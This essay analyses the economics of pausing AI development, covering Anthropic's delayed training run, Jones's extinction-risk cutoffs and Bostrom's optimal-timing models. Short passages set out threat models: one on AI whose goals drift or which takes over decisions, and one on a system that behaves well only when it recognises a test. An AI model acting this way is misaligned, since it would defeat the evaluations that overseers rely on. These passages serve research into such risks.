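On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and make its models more reliable. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a more capable new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

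Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. This condition matters more than the number of weeks. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 80 only because the planner rejects the technology if it proves harmful. A planner who waits and then adopts it regardless of what she learned gets −40, which is worse than adopting it at the start. Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block training or deployment when the risks are unacceptable, so that the decision doesn't depend only on a company's judgement of its own work.

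In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives, doubts that companies should make this judgement at all. He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. Even if Amodei is entirely sincere, a slowdown that preserved Anthropic's lead would serve the company's interests.

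Other critics think his plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites AI safety experts who argue that the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A later Congress could repeal such a ban, so superintelligence could still be built, but too late for people who died in the meantime.

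*AI as Normal Technology* takes the opposite view, predicting that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and arguing that people can stay in control without drastic policies. If so, measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could do more harm than good. The essay recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient to shocks. Waiting is also meant to reduce uncertainty, so much of the disagreement is about whether people can learn enough about AI's dangers without slowing development.

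The two most important governments, those of the US and China, have shown little interest in a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes a US plan for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline could help both countries learn about the danger, but it wouldn't commit either to wait.

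In the same essay, Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains that belief, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so if Amodei still opposed it, his case would have to rest on his other two reasons.

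## How much extinction risk could faster growth justify?

Dario Amodei rejects a full pause in AI development partly because he expects AI's benefits to be large. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction such benefits could justify. He imagines AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the average American rate of the past 150 years. Jones's 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the numbers for two models, one in which society decides how long to run a dangerous AI and another in which it decides whether to adopt AI at all.

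### When to switch the AI off

Suppose AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g for as long as people use it, but brings a yearly extinction risk of δ. (Here δ is not the pure rate of time preference, which Jones writes as ρ.) Society uses the AI for T years, then switches it off. By then, each person consumes c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Consumption stays at c forever. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once.

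If N people each get welfare u(c) a year, expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ.

Another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by the proportion g, but it also brings a probability δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the welfare from one extra dollar. The expected loss from another year of AI is then δ × v(c) and the gain is g, so the planner should stop when

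v(c) = g/δ.

In this calculation, the acceptable risk doesn't depend on population or the discount rate. A larger population raises the gain and the loss by the same proportion, because all N people would enjoy the growth and all N would die in a disaster. Discounting also shrinks both by the same proportion, because each is a constant yearly amount that lasts forever. The discount rate cancels only because the gain and the loss both start immediately. It would matter if the growth took decades to arrive.

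Jones estimates v(c) from the value of a statistical life, the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. In the United States this is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per remaining year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. With 10% growth and a γ of at least 1, the AI is therefore worth starting only if its yearly risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

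### Why the curvature of utility matters so much

How long the planner should continue depends on how quickly v(c) rises as people get richer, which depends on γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), v(c) is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the planner stops when v(c) reaches 10, which happens when ln c is 4. Consumption takes 40 years to reach that point and is then 55 times today's level. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

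The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If δ is 2% instead, the planner should stop when v(c) is 5, but it is already 6, so she never starts.

When γ is 2, welfare is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Nobody's yearly welfare can exceed 7, however rich they become, and the average American is already at 6. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner runs the AI for four and a half years and accepts a 4% risk of extinction.

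The table shows how long she runs the AI and the total risk of extinction she accepts. The results for yearly risks of 1% and 2% are Jones's, and the others follow from his formula.

| Yearly extinction risk | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 2.6% | 14 years, 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% | 6 years, 2.8% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 2.4 years, 2.4% |
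| 2% | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

With log utility, the planner accepts a higher total risk when AI is safer, because she runs it for much longer. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk she accepts approaches 63%. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, she would continue until people consumed more than 10⁴⁰ times as much as today, a figure that is hard to take seriously. With a γ of 2, the total risk she accepts never exceeds about 5.4%.

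People with different incomes would also choose differently. If γ is 2 and the yearly extinction risk is 1%, someone who consumes half the American average would run the AI for about 11 years and accept a total extinction risk of 11%. Someone who consumes twice the average already values a year of life at 13 times her own annual consumption, so she would refuse to start.

Jones is probably right that poorer people have more to gain from growth, but his formula works badly for very low incomes. With a γ of 2, it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that and want to go on living.

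### The highest risk worth accepting

In the adoption model, society chooses once, and AI either kills everyone immediately or never does. Consumption grows gradually, and people are born and die. Jones then calculates the highest one-off risk that the planner should accept. It follows from the same rule as the choice between two options, with U as the total welfare of a future:

cutoff = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

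Let b be the yearly birth rate, m the yearly death rate and R = ρ − b + m. R is an effective discount rate, which is lower when the population grows faster. With a γ of 2, total welfare per person alive today is

U = 7/R − 1/(R + g).

Jones assumes ρ − b is 1% and 1% of people die each year, which makes R 2%. He also assumes the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, so U is 350 − 25, or 325. The table applies the formula to different kinds of AI. Jones doesn't report the case with longer lives and no extra growth, but it helps separate the two benefits.

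| Future | Growth | Yearly death rate | Total welfare | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 1% | 325 | – |
| Fast growth | 10% | 1% | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption | Infinite | 1% | 350 | 7.1% |
| Longer lives only | 2% | 0.5% | 438 | 26% |
| Fast growth and longer lives | 10% | 0.5% | 458 | 29% |
| Infinite consumption and longer lives | Infinite | 0.5% | 467 | 30% |

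Even infinite consumption would justify at most a 7.1% risk of extinction, because people are already close to the upper limit on welfare. The cutoff would be 14% if the economy never grew without AI, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of the benefit anyway, which halves the cutoff.

This result depends on γ being above 1. When γ is just above 1, the cutoff is 35% for fast growth and 93% for infinite consumption. At 1 or below, welfare has no upper limit, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher values of γ.

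But economists disagree about whether γ is as high as 2. The discounting experts whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed typically chose values nearer to 1. At 1.5, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for fast growth, twice as high as at 2. But the experts were choosing a γ for comparing richer and poorer generations, and the right value for gambles with people's lives may be different.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a 2025 conference commentary on Jones's work, the economist Danial Lashkari found even lower values of γ. He notes that when incomes rise by 1%, the value of a statistical life rises by only about 0.5% to 1%, which implies a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

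With a γ of 0.5, the planner in the switch-off model would never turn the AI off, even with a yearly extinction risk of 2%. Rising consumption would increase welfare faster than the risk reduced the chance of survival, so she would accept almost certain extinction for a tiny chance of enormous wealth. This is a good reason to doubt whether evidence from ordinary incomes and small risks can tell us how to value a 55-fold rise in consumption. But the same doubt applies to a γ of 2, which Jones chose partly because lower values give results that he finds hard to accept.

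The upper limit might also rise. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden mentions the objection that new products let rich people live better than any amount of money could have allowed in the past. If the limit rose from 7 to 8 with AI but stayed at 7 without it, the cutoff for infinite consumption would rise from 7% to 19%.

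### Why longer lives justify more risk

In Jones's model, an AI that halves the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. For a planner with a γ of 2, the longer life expectancy alone justifies a 26% risk of extinction, whereas fast growth alone justifies 4.9%. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but in the model an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year, apart from discounting.

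Jones says that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". If ordinary causes kill people at a yearly rate m and AI adds a yearly extinction risk of δ, each person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two risks. AI that cut the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% but brought a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction would leave everyone's chance of survival unchanged. It would also make people richer, so the planner would want it.

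The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medicine. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment is about twice the cutoff for fast growth alone, but far below the cutoff for fast growth and longer lives. Someone who trusts that estimate and this model, with a γ of 2, should reject AI that only makes people richer and accept AI that also halves the death rate. Few technologies have come close to halving the death rate, and the model gives no reason to think that AI will do so just because it speeds up growth.

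### When caring more about the future justifies more risk

A lower discount rate gives more weight to the future that extinction would destroy, so it seems that it should make the planner more careful. If AI brings only consumption, it does. With a γ of 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption is

(1/7) × R/(R + 2%).

The extinction risk that faster growth could justify falls from 7.1% when R is 2% to 3.1% when R is 0.55%, and approaches zero as R approaches zero. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit on welfare anyway. AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction takes away everything that would have come later.

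If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses. Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45%, which makes R 0.55% without AI and only 0.05% with it. With infinite consumption, total welfare is 7/0.0005, or 14,000, compared with about 1,230 without AI. The planner should accept any one-off risk below 91%. The cutoff is still 91% when γ is 3.

Most of this gain comes from additional people. Jones keeps the birth rate per person constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Suppose 1% of people die each year without AI and births exactly replace them. If AI halves the death rate, the population grows by 0.5% a year and is about 150 times larger after 1,000 years. The planner holds the impersonal view, so she counts the welfare of the extra people.

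Jones gives another example to show that the result doesn't require a population that keeps growing. Suppose that N people are born every year, whatever happens, and each lives for L years with yearly welfare u. If the planner doesn't discount and AI has an extinction risk of p, the total welfare of the people alive at any time is

(1 − p) × N × L × u.

If AI doubles L, the number of people alive eventually doubles too, and the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. That risk is still huge, which supports Jones's general point. But the population still doubles in this case, and a third assumption about births gives a very different answer.

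| How births respond when lives become twice as long | Population | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate per person stays the same | Keeps growing | 91% |
| Number of births a year stays the same | Doubles | 50% |
| Births fall enough to offset the longer lives | Same as without AI | 3% |

The 91% and 3% cutoffs assume infinite consumption and an R of 0.55% without AI. The 50% cutoff assumes no discounting and no change in consumption. In the 3% case, people live twice as long, but the planner gains nothing from this because she considers one life of 200 years as good as two of 100 years, though the people whose lives would be longer might well disagree.

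A later version of Jones's paper, which Houlden summarises, separates the rate at which society discounts later generations from the rate at which people discount their own later years. If AI brings infinite consumption and raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people discount their own future at 1% a year, the cutoff is about 25%. This is half the cutoff in the fixed-births example, because people who discount their own future care less about the extra 100 years.

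Adding up welfare across people also makes repeated gambles dangerous. Houlden notes that a planner who maximises expected total welfare would always accept an even chance of extinction if winning slightly more than doubled that total. After ten such gambles, humanity's chance of survival would be less than one in a thousand. An upper limit on each person's welfare prevents rising consumption from doubling the total forever, but population growth could still do so because the model doesn't limit it.

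### What changes if the economy would grow without AI

In the switch-off model, growth stops as soon as society turns the AI off. This makes AI look better than it should, since the economy would almost certainly have grown anyway. Houlden therefore adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and lets both growth and danger arrive over time.

With log utility, the planner should now stop when

v(c) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ,

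where g₀ is growth without AI. AI gets credit only for the extra growth, and extinction destroys a future that would have become richer anyway. The discount rate no longer cancels out, because ordinary growth makes later years more valuable than earlier ones. If AI growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, the planner runs the AI for 15 years at a discount rate of 4%, and for ten years at 2%. At 1%, she doesn't start.

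In the case where ordinary growth made the most difference, Houlden found that the planner would run AI for 15 years instead of 37. At a yearly risk of 1%, this cuts the total risk she accepts from 31% to 14%. The change was modest in most of his other cases. If AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, for instance, losing 2% growth matters much less.

Houlden also examined a pause for safety research. He assumed 30% growth with AI and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, which a six-month pause would cut to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only when γ was low and either the discount rate was also low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In other cases it reduced that value by around 0.4%, because it delayed growth.

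He then let the planner choose the length of the pause, and originally found that she would rarely want one. In August 2025 he reported that, because of an error, his code had found the best option among similar ones instead of the best option overall. With the corrected code, the planner chooses a pause in some additional cases.

### When the danger comes later

Jones assumes that humanity is safe once it survives the adoption of AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that even an AI that initially serves human interests could become dangerous later. Its goals might change as it improves itself, or its actions might have harmful side effects that nobody noticed at first. They call an AI "corrigible" if its goals can adapt to new information without drifting away from what is good for people.

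Their formula for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment uses four probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good goals is not corrigible. Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

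If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 19%. If AI is certain to arrive, p₂ and p₃ are 30%, and p₄ is 50%, the result is 20%. These are illustrations, not estimates, but they show why the probability of disaster alone can't settle the decision. In the 19% case, there is a 50% chance that transformative AI never arrives, while in the 20% case, there is a 70% chance that it arrives and people stay in control.

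Growiec and Prettner think growth could explode only if AI took over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. In their model, AI under human control would bring faster growth than today's, with no existential risk from AI. This suggests an option that Jones leaves out, which is to use powerful AI but keep people in charge. Growiec and Prettner doubt it would last, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that didn't.

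Growiec and Prettner conclude that the planner should spend a great deal to reduce extinction risk, and might give up transformative AI if she could not reduce the risk to zero. She might accept more risk if welfare had no upper limit, but she would still spend heavily on safety. They argue that the world is spending far too little on reducing the risk.

Whether the danger lasts also makes a large difference in Jones's adoption model. With a γ of 2 and no gain in life expectancy, fast growth justifies a one-off extinction risk of 4.9%. If the risk continued every year, the planner would accept only about 0.1% a year. Another reason Growiec and Prettner's conclusion is more cautious than Jones's 29% is that their planner values consumption and humanity's survival, but not longer individual lives.

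### What the models leave out

Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". With log utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the advice from 40 years of AI to none. The adoption model calculates a cutoff for acceptable risk instead of assuming a risk, but a planner still needs an estimate of the real risk to compare with it. Lashkari asks whether the planner should be especially averse to risks whose probabilities are unknown. The planner might then judge each option by its worst plausible probability. If the cutoff were 4.9% and credible estimates ranged from 1% to 10%, the planner would reject AI, even if 1% seemed much more likely.

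Jones also acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Either way, each person faces a 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, as Parfit did.

This equality holds even though the planner counts future people, because the population growth rate in the model doesn't depend on how many people are alive. If a disaster kills a tenth of humanity, every later population is a tenth smaller too. If survivors eventually restored the population to its earlier path, killing 10% of people would be a temporary loss, and a 10% chance of extinction would be much worse. The cutoffs would then be too high for anyone who compares extinction with ordinary deaths in this way, as Jones suggests.

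Finally, neither of Jones's models allows safety research to reduce the danger, though his later paper on spending does consider this. He says the calculations apply once people can't make AI any safer, so a cutoff of 4.9% doesn't mean society should adopt AI as soon as the risk falls to 4%. In the fast-growth example, adopting AI at a 4% risk raises expected welfare from 325 to 328. Cutting the risk to 1% first would raise it to 338, ignoring the cost of the research and any delay.

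## Do people alive today gain from moving fast?

Jones's planner accepts large risks mainly because AI might lengthen lives. Bostrom makes that benefit central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks when superintelligence should arrive if the only aim is to help people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which he took in *Astronomical Waste*, for future work. He also leaves out questions he calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds have moral status.

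In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom warns that finding the best date overall requires considering other factors too. He told a critic there that he would defend the person-affecting view only as a possible part of a more plausible view, not as the correct one. His results therefore describe what living people stand to gain, which is only part of what a society should consider.

### The highest risk worth taking

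If a person's yearly chance of death stays constant at m, her remaining life expectancy is 1/m years. Bostrom's figures of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch therefore imply yearly death rates of 2.5% (m₀) and about 0.07% (m₁).

Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. Never launching gives the average person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. Launching now, with a probability x of killing everyone, gives (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

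x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

| Quality of life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk if people then live 1,400 more years | If they live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

A person who wants to live longer could reasonably refuse to launch even when the risk is below the 97% limit. For example, launching with a 96% chance that everyone dies immediately would still raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56.

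### How long to wait for a safer launch

A society can also launch later, once research has made the technology safer. Suppose the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, so that after t years it is p = p₀e^(−rt). The average person's remaining life expectancy is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p)/m₁.

The first term counts the years she lives before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years she would gain. Setting the derivative to zero shows that she should wait as long as

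r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p).

Waiting a little longer cuts the launch risk (r × p) and lets her live in the meantime (m₁), but she might die before a launch that would have succeeded (m₀ × (1 − p)). The best moment comes when the launch risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Binder's rule gives almost the same answer, but it omits m₁ because it assigns no value to the time before the launch. The table shows p* and the best wait for different rates of safety progress. The waits come from Bostrom's forum version, and the values of p* come from his formula.

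| Yearly cut in the launch risk | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
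| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

(The forum table prints 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader spotted the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research cuts the risk by only 0.1% a year, people die much faster than the technology becomes safer, so there is little point in waiting. If research cuts it by 99% a year, people should insist on a very low risk, but they can have it within months. Long waits make sense only when progress falls between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

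In the model, launching at once can therefore be the best choice despite a 50% chance of killing everyone, provided that safety research is nearly useless. Never launching is best only when the risk is above 97%, although many people would see useless safety research as a reason never to launch.

### What moves the date

Bostrom then accounts for discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, and the diminishing value of extra years. The table shows the effect of adding them one at a time, assuming the launch risk falls by 10% a year.

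| Version of the model | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also lose value as lives get longer | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting delays the launch because most of the extra 1,400 years lie far in the future, whereas a failed launch would kill people now. With a pure rate of time preference ρ, the threshold falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

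A better life after the launch makes people more impatient, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, launching immediately is never best if the risk is above about 34%, however good life afterwards would be. When life afterwards would be that good, surviving to reach it matters most, and waiting still improves the odds of survival.

How good life is after the launch can also determine whether discounting lengthens or shortens the best wait. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life after the launch is no better than now. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the better life to begin.

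The last row reflects the idea that ten more years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom applies curvature to years of life instead of consumption and takes a γ of 0.26 from health economics. With this value, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times.

He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. His γ of 0.26 is consistent with that refusal, but it also implies that someone with 40 years left should accept the toss if winning raised that to about 102. Most people would probably refuse that too, so 0.26 may understate how cautious people are about gambling with their lives.

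### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety research will speed up once developers have a system capable enough to deploy, because they can then study that system directly and use it to help with the research. He therefore divides the wait into the time before such a system exists and a deliberate pause before its full deployment.

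In his scenarios, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25% a year for the next 12 months. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. The table shows what this means for a 50% risk, using the 5% rate.

| Length of the pause | Launch risk |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 3.6 months | 35% |
| 1.3 years | 26% |
| 6.3 years | 20% |

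The first 16 months cut the risk by 24 percentage points, and the next five years by only another six. If a deployable system existed today, the best pause in this scenario would be 1.3 years, or 6.3 years if the starting risk were 80% or more. In most of Bostrom's other scenarios, the best pause is also between a few months and a few years.

If people could speed up development as well as pause it, speeding it up would often be the better choice. Suppose that a deployable system is ten years away and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then. The best plan is to pause for 3.6 months once the system is ready and launch at a risk of about 8%. If developers could build the system immediately, it would be better to build it now, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 10%. The faster plan adds two percentage points of risk but launches nine years sooner, and a fifth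 of the people now alive would die in those nine years.

Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the model assumes that a pause would be just as productive without ten years of earlier research. If the early months of a pause are productive only because researchers have spent years developing methods, hurrying would lose some of that benefit. The model also assumes that a developer who has just raced to build the system will be willing to stop.

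### Testing before the launch

A pause of fixed length can't be adjusted to what people learn during it. In a further model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, and that its launch risk might be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a launch risk of 30% has a 30% chance of failing the test.

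The seven risks average 50%, so by the first test that average has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. One test can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but repeated failures are strong evidence that a system is very dangerous.

If a planner can test the system, the best plan is to let the launch date depend on the results. In one scenario, a planner without tests would wait 3.9 years whatever the true initial risk. With tests, she would wait an average of 1.4 years if that risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Across all seven possible risk levels, testing raises the average wait to five years and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, but people are still better off overall.

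Bostrom stresses that tests help only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. He also assumes that a system's behaviour in tests reflects how dangerous it is. A system that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass too often, and the planner would launch too early.

### How a pause could go wrong

These models assume that one planner can choose the launch date. In practice, Bostrom warns, a pause could come too early, seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later, when stopping would help more. A ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban, AI might advance dangerously fast once it ended. Enforcing the ban might also require surveillance that continues after the ban ends.

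He also worries that a short pause could become permanent. If the people deciding are always healthy and have decades left to live, they may keep choosing to wait a little longer. By the time they are old, younger people with the same reason to delay may have replaced them.

The kind of pause matters. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's postponed training run is roughly this kind of pause. But Bostrom thought the leaders were only months ahead, which leaves little time. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. A global ban might prevent secret national projects if inspectors could verify it, but it would be the hardest to end.

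Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures. He also mentions possible benefits of campaigning for a pause, such as more money for safety research. His list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it can't show that pausing would do more harm than good. He says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

### The old, the sick and the poor

An average life expectancy of 40 years hides a conflict between people who would live long enough to benefit from a delay and people who wouldn't. The table applies the basic model to people with different amounts of time left, assuming the launch risk falls by 10% a year. The 40-year row is Bostrom's, and the others follow from his formula.

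| Remaining life expectancy | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 48% | None | 4 months |
| 20 years | 32% | None | 4.3 years |
| 40 years | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 years | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |

If the risk started at 50% and everyone waited the 9.4 years that suit the average person, someone with a life expectancy of ten years would have about a 61% chance of dying before the wait ended. The table probably understates the conflict, because it holds each person's annual chance of death constant. At the rate Bostrom uses for healthy people in their early twenties, a 20-year-old has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next decade, so she loses very little by waiting.

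People with hard lives also have more to gain and less to lose. If superintelligence doubled someone's quality of life, they should accept a risk of up to 67%, even if it added only 20 years to their life expectancy. This assumes that the benefits would reach poor people, and Bostrom doesn't address whether they would.

Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a position called prioritarianism. To apply it here, suppose we can launch now with a 50% risk or in ten years with a 5% risk.

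| Remaining life expectancy | Expected years if we launch now | Expected years if we wait | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 700 | 496 | −204 |
| 60 years | 700 | 1,135 | +435 |

If there is one person of each kind and their years count equally, waiting is better. If the years of the person with less time left count more than about 2.1 times as much, launching now is better. Giving priority to the worst off can therefore justify a 50% risk that would not be justified if everyone's years counted equally.

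Whether priority for the worst off favours speed or delay depends on who counts as worst off. If it is the people with the fewest years left, that favours speed, but if it is the people who have had the fewest years so far, that favours the young and so supports delay. Bostrom rejects the second definition with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a drug, when there is only one dose. He sees no reason to prefer the younger one, and suggests looking at the total length of each person's life instead.

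In rich countries, this too tends to favour speed. Young people today can expect to live longer in total than most old people, since they will benefit from decades of medical progress. The pattern is less clear in poor countries, where many infants die. Although poor countries have younger populations, Bostrom says people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

He also considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. This would favour much longer delays, because a launch would put the young at risk for little benefit to the old. He replies that old age seems to offer little mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent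 health.

The study shows that many old people value their lives highly, but it doesn't settle how to compare their claims with those of the young. Bostrom judges who is worst off by how long people would live without superintelligence. If we judge instead by how long they actually live, the worst off might be the children who die in a failed launch. A prioritarian who judges by final outcomes could therefore want a slower launch.

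### Objections to the model

Like Jones's models, this one treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom accepts this in a note, saying that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of people killed. But if 97% died, about 240 million people would survive and could carry on what others had started. Many living people care about that difference, even if they expect to be dead either way.

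Bostrom also argues that the tolerable chance of launching a superintelligence with harmful goals might be as high as 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. This argument holds only if the survivors still get very long and good lives, and a system that had killed most of humanity might not provide them.

Failure could also be worse than death. One reader of Bostrom's forum post suggested that a small group might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to 49%.

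Commenting on the Bostrom post, Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and healthy lives, since they also want their children to do well and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that love for one's children is a reason to delay and love for one's parents is a reason to move fast, so the two may roughly cancel out. He agreed that people might also want humanity to survive, but said this belonged in the separate analysis he had put aside.

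That is a large omission, because even a modest concern for the future changes the result. Another reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. The average person's life expectancy would then be about 1,008 years instead of 1,120. That loss of 112 years is nearly three times the 40 years she can expect today, and nobody knows whether people would accept it.

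Another critic complained that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already give little weight to people who don't yet exist, and often leave them large debts. The critic accepted that governments favour the living, but pointed out that favouring the living is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

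The case for speed also depends on radical life extension. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best wait would be about 11 years instead of eight months. Bostrom calls a life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents or allow people to copy their minds onto computers. Those possibilities could justify a higher figure, but they don't address doubts that anyone can stop ageing soon.

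If people could stop ageing without superintelligence, they would have much less reason to hurry. Bostrom tested this by letting the death rate fall to one in 1,400 a year as soon as a deployable system exists. If such a system exists today, the best pause for a 50% risk rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it rises to about 15 years.

One commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He added that medical progress has been slow so far and that very few people choose to be frozen.

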